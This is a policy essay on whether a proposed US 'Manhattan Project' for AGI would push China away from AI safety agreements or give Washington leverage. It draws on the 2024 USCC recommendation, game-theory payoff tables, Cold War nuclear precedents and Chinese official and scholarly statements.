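# Would a US government AGI crash program deter China from joining AI safety agreements?

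## What was proposed, and has the United States done it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. On 19 November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the federal government race to build AGI through a program like the one that produced the first atomic bombs. This would be a crash program, meaning a large, urgent, government-funded effort to reach a goal before any rival does. Critics said the plan would signal to Beijing that Washington meant to win rather than bargain, just when the two countries needed rules for dangerous AI. Some supporters of an American lead argued instead that China would negotiate only if it faced a stronger opponent.

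People who argue about this often confuse three things: the commission's proposal, the race between private companies, and US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The race, whose competitors include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China, needs no act of Congress and was well under way before the commission took up the subject. A San Francisco lab that trains a bigger model is not carrying out a crash program, and a Chinese official who complains about the chip controls is not necessarily reacting to one.

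### The recommendation

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. The commission is bipartisan, has 12 members, and cannot make policy. In the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong described it as known for hawkish proposals. All 12 members voted for the 2024 report, which makes 32 recommendations, and they put the AGI program first among the ten they considered most important.

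The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that equal or beat people in every kind of thinking and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of this definition goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of AGI and is close to what most writers call superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The commission has kept the definition, and a glossary in its *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open AI models, refers back to it. A foreign government that read the definition closely would find more to worry about than the term "AGI" suggests.

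The commission proposed two specific measures. First, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies mostly rely on yearly appropriations, and a company would be reluctant to build a data center on a one-year commitment. Second, the secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government have its orders filled first. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated or ordinary commercial ones, so the AGI project would have priority if chips or electrical transformers ran short. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, took the rating to mean top priority for funding as well as resources, but Congress would still have to provide the funding.

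The recommendation does not specify a funding amount, lead agency or deadline, and it does not mention safety. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea to the other commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

The proposal took its name from the Manhattan Project, the US Army program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. At its height the project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making, and the United States hid it from the Soviet Union, then an ally. It ended with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Washington Times (2024) described the Manhattan Project, the commission's model, as a secret wartime crash project for the first nuclear bomb.

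Kuiken seems to have meant something more mundane. He saw both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings as cases of the government contracting with industry to reach a goal. But the commission could have named Apollo instead, which NASA ran largely in public and which produced no weapon. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely relayed a remark from X that the choice was revealing. That may read too much into a label. Still, the name "Manhattan Project" suggests secrecy and a weapon, whatever the commissioners intended, and a Chinese planner has only the label and a few lines of text to go on.

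### The commissioners' reasons

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He said that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). His claim that China was racing is disputed, and Lovely challenged it the same day.

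*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC chapter behind the recommendation, describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" across a range of technologies that includes batteries, biotechnology and quantum technology as well as AI. On AI, the commission found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models, with each side holding some advantages in data. This is an odd basis for a new Manhattan Project, because the scientists who pressed for the first one feared that Germany was ahead.

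Kuiken's answer, in effect, was that nobody should trust estimates of who was ahead. The Axios interview took place in early February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek had startled American investors with a cheap and capable model. Kuiken recalled telling the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further along than they had thought. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, worried more about Americans being "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead" than about light regulation at home.

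Axios also asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That addresses who should control AGI, but Axios had asked about whether anyone can. Kuiken did acknowledge that there were risks along the way and that "we" would need to have conversations about them, but didn't say with whom.

The recommendation does not mention a bargain with China, and neither do Helberg's remarks to Reuters or the edited interview that Axios published. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the commissioners cited bargaining power in support of another of their ten recommendations. They urged Congress to repeal China's permanent normal trade relations, partly because repeal could give Washington "more leverage to address unfair trade behaviors".

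USCC members were critical of talks with China. They wrote that China had used "the promise of bilateral dialogues on narrow areas of common interest" to try to derail American competition, and that a late 2023 agreement to cooperate on a handful of subjects, including AI, had not changed China's behavior. The commission proposed that the US race, but not that it negotiate afterwards. The leverage argument, that a large US lead would make China readier to accept an agreement, therefore has to come from other people, though it may still be a good one.

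### What has happened since

As far as the public record shows, Congress had neither created nor funded such a program by early December 2026. The closest it came was a clause in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 that told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. By autumn 2026, Congress was fighting over AI safety rules. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the end of that month, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump on the safety of their most advanced models.

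The commission also moved on, at least in public. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) again includes a grand national goal, but it is "Quantum First" by 2030. The entries around it cover biotechnology, manufacturing, drones and chip controls (the commission wanted China to rent the best American chips through the cloud instead of buying them), and none revives the AGI program. However, Recommendation 8, on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot know what it contains.

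Schriver and Kuiken, who defended the AGI plan to Axios, are now the commission's chair and vice chair, according to the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November. The report makes 30 recommendations. The AI proposals summarized in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are defensive and do not include an AGI program. The commission wants independent security reviews before Americans use Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in sensitive settings, and it wants chip exporters to certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. Kuiken's own priority had changed by August, when he told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation.

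That remark comes from 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Shanghai news site's hostile write-up of the Reuters story. It also reports that Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the first in seven years, and complained afterwards that many of the meetings it had sought never took place. Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, said the Chinese side sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. If Simon is right, a USCC proposal can do some damage in Beijing without becoming law.

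Meanwhile, the Trump administration has launched two efforts that, at first glance, look more like an AGI crash program. One is the Genesis Mission, which Trump started by executive order in November 2025 and called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its goal is to use AI for science, not to build AGI. The order directs the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train AI models on them, and use those models on hard problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. Some of the work may well be secret, since the department descends from the Manhattan Project and runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. But Trump published the order, and it provides for partnerships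 with companies and universities.

The other is the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that month. Since September 2026 the administration has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name alone is not evidence of a plan to build AI far beyond human ability. Because the intelligence chief leads it, the task force is probably closer to the Manhattan Project in secrecy than Genesis is. Its funding is not obviously close to the Manhattan Project's, because a president can create a task force with an announcement, while a program on the scale the USCC had in mind would need Congress to pay for it. The task force could grow into something larger, and an observer in Beijing who knew only its name and its leader might reasonably assume that it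 already had.

The United States has no public AGI crash program, so nobody has been able to observe China's response to one. Any evidence comes from China's responses to other things, such as the chip controls, the race between companies, or the written proposal for a crash program.

### What would count as an agreement

"AI safety agreement" is also a vague term. It can mean any of four steps, and a government might readily take the weakest but refuse the strongest.

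1. Regular talks, in which officials compare worries and commit themselves to little more than meeting again. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting of this sort on AI in Geneva in May 2024.
2. Warnings about incidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear war. An AI version might cover a model that had slipped out of its developer's control.
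3. Pledges that nobody checks. On 16 November 2024, three days before the USCC published its report, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can look inside the other's command system to see whether it is so.
4. Verified limits on development, for instance a cap on the computing power that goes into training a model, with some means of catching cheats. The arms control precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases.

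Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks are unofficial talks between experts, often scientists or retired officials, who may report back to their governments. Track II talks can help prepare for any of the four steps, but only governments can take those steps. A Chinese professor who signs a Track II statement does not commit the Chinese government to it.

A crash program would affect some of these steps more than others. Talks commit a government to little, and one that thinks it is falling behind may want them more than before, if only to find out what the other side is doing. Even bitter rivals can benefit from a warning about an accident. A cap on development would be harder to agree on, because the United States could hardly accept one and continue a program "dedicated to racing" to AGI. To sign, it would have to stop the program or at least hold it below the cap, and China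 would have to believe that it had.

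## Would a crash program drive China away or give Washington leverage?

Critics of a crash program and those who think a lead would give Washington leverage both argue from theory, role-playing exercises and the Cold War, because there is no American program to observe.

### How a program could drive China away

Critics argue that a crash program would look hostile to Beijing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the premise behind most calls to race: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps because it could disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders can follow the same reasoning. If the premise is right, an American project threatens China's survival, and Beijing would be mistaken to treat it as ordinary industrial policy. American advocates have done little to ease this concern.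 In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of using AI for "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the phrase is unlikely to reassure the Chinese Communist Party.

The commissioners saw their proposal as protection against a Chinese surprise, but their defensive motives would not do much to reassure China. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself safer makes another feel threatened and respond in kind.

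Washington could try to reassure China by promising to stop short of some dangerous level, or to share what it built. China would have reason to doubt that the promise would last. A later president could drop it, and nobody could enforce it once the United States had a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think that no realistic promise between states can outweigh a threat to national survival, so they put more weight on verification.

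Secrecy would make verification harder. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors need to see enough to be sure the other side is complying, but no state will let them see so much that its security suffers. Katzke and Futerman apply this explanation to superintelligence and are fairly optimistic, because building it would probably take giant data centers that satellites can spot and that states could keep apart from their other military computing. That optimism fits a world without a crash program. If the Pentagon ran one with classified data and cleared staff, inspectors would be asking to enter something like a weapons laboratory. China could still see the buildings from space, but it could not tell what was going on inside them and would probably assume the worst.

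China might then start its own program. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons. A country that races may convince its rival that it can escape domination only by racing, and may also convince it, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible. The race would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they worry that American talk of a race could change that. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so the later one is more of an update than independent support.

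The United States has raced against a rival that was barely competing before. In the late 1950s, Garrison Lovely recalled in Obsolete, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the fear helped justify a large buildup. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

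The closest thing to an experiment is an exercise in which China, rather than the US, launched the crash program. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it at RAND, an American research organization. Participants advising a US president learned that China had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. If Chinese advisers split in the same way, both camps could cite a US crash program in support of their position, and the result would depend on which camp Xi Jinping listened to. This conclusion is weaker than the one the critics want, and Chinese officials may not think like participants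 playing American ones.

Some people who take part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts have made related complaints. Paul Triolo, who joined a closed-door meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China introduced its AI safety institute, argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that neither government would want to cooperate on slowing down while each feared that the other would reach AGI first. After a dialogue in Tokyo co-hosted by his organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists, Kulacki (2025) disputed the American story of a desperate race in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. But Triolo was mainly criticizing the chip controls and Kulacki the race story, so neither article shows what participants in unofficial talks think of the commission's proposal. Triolo also thought that US policy had already blocked progress on an international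 safety regime by 2025. If he was right, a crash program would do less additional harm than the critics suggest, because some trust had already been lost.

### A lead as bargaining power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought an American lead was the way to get a safety agreement with China. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could "cash in" part of the lead by slowing down at the dangerous moment to work on safety. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its internal affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to take control of AGI development by 2028, according to a critical reply by Mark Brakel of the Future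 of Life Institute. His plan is therefore fairly close to a crash program.

In 2024, Amodei proposed a strategy he called an entente, which relied on a coalition of democracies instead of a single government project. The democracies would secure their chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them, until even their worst adversaries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world" (quoted in The Cairo Review). That bargain required adversaries to give up competing with democracies, which is much more than China would have to do under a safety agreement. Because the strategy relied partly on chip controls, its success or failure would be weak evidence about the effects of a crash program.

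Amodei's position has since shifted, and in September 2026 he called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws for the leading labs that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait would give up part of the American lead in exchange for safety, which Aschenbrenner calls cashing in the lead. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

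The basic idea of leverage is reasonable, but there are problems with the details. States do sign agreements when the consequences of refusing get worse, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said the American lead made AI talks with China possible.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen asks what the winner does next. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China then knows AGI is possible and starts an emergency program to catch up. In the meantime, the United States could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, license AGI to China to buy it off, or just enjoy the economic growth. Gwern complains that advocates of racing never say which. Aschenbrenner, however, did propose offering China a deal. But China would have little reason to accept poor terms if it expected to catch up within a year.

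The lead would therefore have to be long, but it now seems short. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in 2026, down from 12 to 14. He adds in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington loses leverage as the two countries' technology industries separate, because China depends less on the United States. A crash program would aim to widen the gap, but it would have to widen it a great deal.

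A long lead would also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. They do not think such a war is certain, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think the risk would rise if China could see American AI improving itself at runaway speed, which is close to when Aschenbrenner would make his offer. Katzke and Futerman think China would leave an American project alone only if it did not grasp what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. In that last case, China would feel little pressure to accept American terms.

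War games give some support to both worries. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races often led to negotiations near the end, especially when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically. Under time pressure, the negotiators usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. When the two governments were mostly uninvolved, American companies were more likely to win, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China. The results of such games depend heavily on who plays them, but they suggest that late in a race is a bad time to start negotiating.

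Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would use a lead to get a safety regime. The Trump administration says it wants global AI dominance and, in their view, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The voluntary safety accord that Trump and AI company heads signed in September 2026 is weak evidence against their view.

### The argument in numbers

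A small example with invented numbers shows when leverage works. The United States and China can each restrain their AGI development or race. China's payoff is 3 if both restrain, 2 if only China races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the United States races. Let *p* be China's estimate of the chance that the United States will restrain itself. China's expected payoff is then 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. China therefore does at least as well by restraining itself when *p* is 1/2 or more.

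Suppose China initially puts *p* at 0.6. Restraint is then worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so China chooses restraint. Critics argue that an American crash program would lower *p* enough to reverse that choice. If *p* falls to 0.3, restraint is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3, so China races and there is no deal.

Suppose the program also gives the United States such a lead that a mutual race would leave China with −1. Racing is then worth 3*p* − 1 to China, which is always less than the 3*p* it gets from restraint. The leverage argument works in this case, because China restrains itself at *p* = 0.3 and would do so even if it were certain that the United States would race. But an American lead would probably also hurt China if it held back while the United States raced. If that payoff drops from 0 to −2, restraint is worth 5*p* − 2, and China again needs *p* to be at least 1/2.

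| Illustrative case | Both restrain | Only China races | Both race | Only the US races | Chance of US restraint that China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large US lead | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| US lead makes a mutual race worse for China | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | None |
| US lead also makes restraining alone worse | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1/2 |
| No large US lead, but racing alone pays China more | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

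A US lead gives Washington leverage only if it worsens China's prospects in a race more than it increases the risk to China of holding back. That requires a believable US promise not to exploit China's restraint. The offer of noninterference that Aschenbrenner proposed is such a promise, but the United States would be making it just as it gained the power to break it.

If China's payoff from racing alone is 4, as in the last row, China does better by racing whatever it expects the United States to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust won't solve it. Only verification or penalties can help, by reducing the gain from cheating.

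Much therefore depends on the payoffs, and researchers choose very different ones. Katzke and Futerman give each country a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. A fall in that estimate from 0.6 to 0.3 would not change the decision, although a crash program already under way might push it close to zero. In one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables, racing alone has the same payoff as mutual restraint, so any doubt that the other side will hold back makes racing the better choice. They hope that cooperation can bring extra benefits that would make restraint the better choice.

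*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which the US and China each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below 1/2. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average, before subtracting *c*. If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable as long as each country expects it of the other. For example, with made-up figures, if *x* is 0.3 and *A* is 100 more than *B*, the gain is 20, so a loss of 25 to each country would make restraint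 stable.

In both versions of the model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does best to accelerate too, because the rival's choice has already imposed the cost *c* on everyone and joining the race adds no further danger. This supports the critics, since China would speed up if it believed a US crash program was under way. But the model treats the countries as identical, so it doesn't cover cases where one has a large lead. Abraham and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to later work, along with the possibility that two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one.

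### Two nuclear precedents

In 1946 the United States had enormous leverage because it alone possessed the atomic bomb. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Baruch Plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union, which had begun its own crash program in earnest in August 1945, tested a bomb in 1949.

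This looks like the third row of the table. If Stalin had accepted, he would have restrained his own program while the United States still had bombs, with only an American promise to protect him. But the case is a poor guide to AGI in some ways. Stalin had spies inside the Manhattan Project and did not want foreign inspectors in his country on almost any terms, so a gentler American policy might have failed too. The United States had already built and used its weapon, but an AGI program would start with a lead of months. And nobody feared that an atomic bomb would escape its makers' control and pursue its own goals, so the Soviet Union had less reason to want everyone to slow down.

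The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a much better case for leverage. In December 1979, NATO responded to new Soviet SS-20 missiles by deciding to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe, and offered at the same time to negotiate limits. The deployment did drive Moscow away at first. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and stayed away for more than a year. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated this class of missiles on both sides.

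The missiles were not the only reason for the treaty, because Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on arms. NATO was also responding to weapons the Soviet Union had already deployed, whereas China probably has no AGI crash program to trade away. NATO offered to negotiate when it announced its missiles, but the commission's recommendation includes no such offer. A treaty on AGI would also be harder to verify. Inspectors could count the missiles and watch crews destroy them, but they could not be nearly as sure that a country had deleted every copy of a model.

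## What have Chinese officials and experts said?

Chinese reactions to the commission's proposal would be better evidence than Cold War analogies, but few are public. The known ones come from scholars and state newspapers, not policymakers.

### The recommendation and the Genesis Mission

No Chinese Foreign Ministry comment on the USCC's proposed AGI program has surfaced, although Chinese officials have denounced the commission over other issues. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*, a transcript from the day after the USCC published its report, contains no question about the commission and no mention of AGI. The Hong Kong government criticized the report that day for claiming that the territory had lost autonomy, according to Wang (2024), in *HKSAR govt strongly disapproves of so-called US commission ‘report’*. The ministry's Hong Kong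 office made a similar complaint about the 2025 report, according to The Standard's *Beijing's Hong Kong office slams US report*. Chinese officials may have complained about the AGI program in private, or they may have thought that an unfunded recommendation did not merit a reply.

The state newspaper China Daily did mention the program, in *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024). The article quoted a Chinese scholar on trade, but on AGI it quoted an American, Anthony Moretti of Robert Morris University. Moretti said that a government that considers everything a threat has "nowhere to go in terms of cooperation". This is close to the critics' argument, but it is an American professor's opinion that a Chinese newspaper chose to print.

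The fullest Chinese response came on 30 December 2024 from an unnamed expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research institute under the industry ministry. The headline of Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024) is hostile, but the article is almost admiring. The expert treated AGI as an economic prize that would help industries such as cloud computing, and expected Washington to spend much more on AI research. The expert said other countries should take the proposal as a "call to action" to put technology first, plan for the long term and pool their resources, as the Manhattan Project had. The expert stopped short of asking Beijing for its own AGI project, though a Chinese official could easily draw that lesson. The article does not discuss talks, safety or any threat to China's survival. Global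 Times belongs to the Communist Party, so the party presumably found these views acceptable, but a short opinion piece in English is weak evidence of what Chinese planners think.

A year later, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, reviewed Trump's program to use AI for science in *America’s Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025). Li thought the order creating the program was aimed at China even though it named no country, but dismissed the Manhattan Project comparison as "little more than a political rallying point". Building the bomb required solving a narrow set of physics and engineering problems, which a secret project could do, but Li argued that AI depends on constant improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, and that talent and technology cross borders. Li also doubted that the mission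 would last, because the administration had cut research funding and the power grid was already strained. Li did not call for a Chinese counterpart or for talks. If Li is right that concentrating resources is the wrong way to develop AI, China has no reason to copy the Americans, which is roughly the opposite of what the CCID expert implied.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University took American intentions more seriously. Lu's essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Lu treats the Genesis Mission as the latest step in an American push toward AGI that began in 2016, under Barack Obama, and counts Stargate, a private data center venture led by OpenAI, as part of the government's strategy. If officials in Beijing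 share this view, they already think Washington has a plan for AGI, and a formal crash program would surprise them less than its critics expect.

On 26 September 2026, after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", a ministry spokesperson said that China "respects the U.S. formulation" and that all parties could discuss the technology and "seek consensus", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The two presidents had just met, so the ministry had good reason to be polite. The comment was also about a change of vocabulary, and it came about a week before Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force.

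### What might start a Chinese program

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, published *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire* around the end of 2024, after a two-week trip to China. He had found plenty of technical skill there but little money or political will for a push to AGI. When he asked what might prompt the government to make that push, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile project led by the US government would do it fastest, especially if its explicit goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily be self-defeating, and that Americans who wanted to keep their lead would do better to stay quiet or to tighten export restrictions a great deal.

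This is weak evidence, because Todd's summary of the answers includes no names or numbers, and most of the people he asked had no answer. The suggestion is a guess about how Xi Jinping's government would behave, and the mood in China has changed since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Todd was also worried about a rival Chinese program, but China could pursue one and still negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty after a buildup on both sides.

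Travelers' reports can also change in the retelling. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, Gwern wrote that the physicist Steve Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in an AI arms race when he visited in 2024. A reply, *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, went back to Hsu's own words, which described not a lack of interest but a "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise, and that China would get its AI training done despite the chip war. People who are sure they can catch up may not panic at an American program, but they also won't rush to make concessions to it.

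### Offers to cooperate

In 2026, several prominent Chinese figures called for cooperation on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their statements around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. At a Davos session in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the Track I dialogue on AI to resume. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Shortly before the May summit, Xie Feng, the current ambassador to Washington, said that China and the US should "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off".

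The Tsinghua center has made the most detailed proposals. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the center's deputy director, Xiao (2026), suggested starting with emergency contacts in each government, who would warn each other about major AI accidents and unexpected behavior in advanced models. A technical working group could compare testing methods. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants Britain, France and Russia to join the pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so he also wants China and the United States to work out which uses are unacceptable.

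These proposals cover talks, warnings about incidents and unverified pledges. Neither Xiao nor Sun proposes a verified limit on AI development, the strongest kind of agreement, and Sun points out that problems with verification and a lack of trust already hold back arms control. Their proposals therefore don't show that a US crash program would prevent such an agreement, because China might refuse one anyway.

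Xiao asked both governments to protect the talks by not imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and by no longer treating every AI development as a matter of rivalry. She did not list a government AGI program among the things to avoid, although calling one a "Manhattan Project" would probably add to the rhetoric of rivalry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would not accept "being folded passively into" safety rules that the United States alone had written. This weakens the leverage argument, because a country negotiating from a commanding lead is likely to want to write the rules.

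Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, warned that China and the United States could "win the race but lose security" in military AI. Qi thought this was worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each country also wants to use AI to shift the balance in its own favor. Qi would probably see an AGI program with the Pentagon's priority rating as an attempt to do that.

Chinese officials and scholars have an interest in appearing cooperative, especially in English and to foreign audiences, and they risk very little by calling for dialogue. Fu, Xiao and Sun are also not entirely independent of one another, because Fu is the founding chair of the center where Xiao and Sun work. But Xiao's criticism of her own government is harder to dismiss as public relations. She wrote that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks.

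Other commentators were much more suspicious of the United States. In July 2026, Asia Times (2026) described a view common in Chinese state media that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing. A Global Times commentary that month said America's "panic makes sense" now that Chinese models could compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected the talks to produce only "toothless risk management clauses", because the United States would not give China what it wanted, including access to technology and looser export controls. He thought Trump mainly wanted a success before the midterm elections.

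In this account, China has the leverage. Bessent has said that the American lead made the talks possible, while Chinese state media credit China's progress, and both are telling domestic audiences what those audiences would like to hear. Such commentators might see a crash program as more proof of American panic, and in that case it would make Beijing less willing to make concessions. Chen's complaint also suggests that Beijing might want chips in return for an agreement, and an American promise to slow down would not provide them.

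### Is Beijing already racing?

If China were already doing all it could to reach AGI, critics could no longer object that a US crash program would start a race.

The China specialist Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". He said they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are especially keen on robots. Spending fits his account, since Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, made a similar case in September 2025 in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He called the story of a two-sided race powerful but misleading, since Beijing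 was pursuing long-term development. Even China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which American hawks often cite, aimed for an industry worth one trillion yuan. Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete that this is ordinary industrial growth, far less than anyone would expect from AGI.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes AGI as a goal of the Chinese government as well as of companies. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for AGI that would learn from use in the city's industries. A second group, led by Peking University, is building a "large-scale social simulator" of life in the city. Officials could use the simulator to govern Wuhan, and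 AI could learn from it. In January 2025, China's main science funding agency included this kind of simulation in its guide for AGI research.

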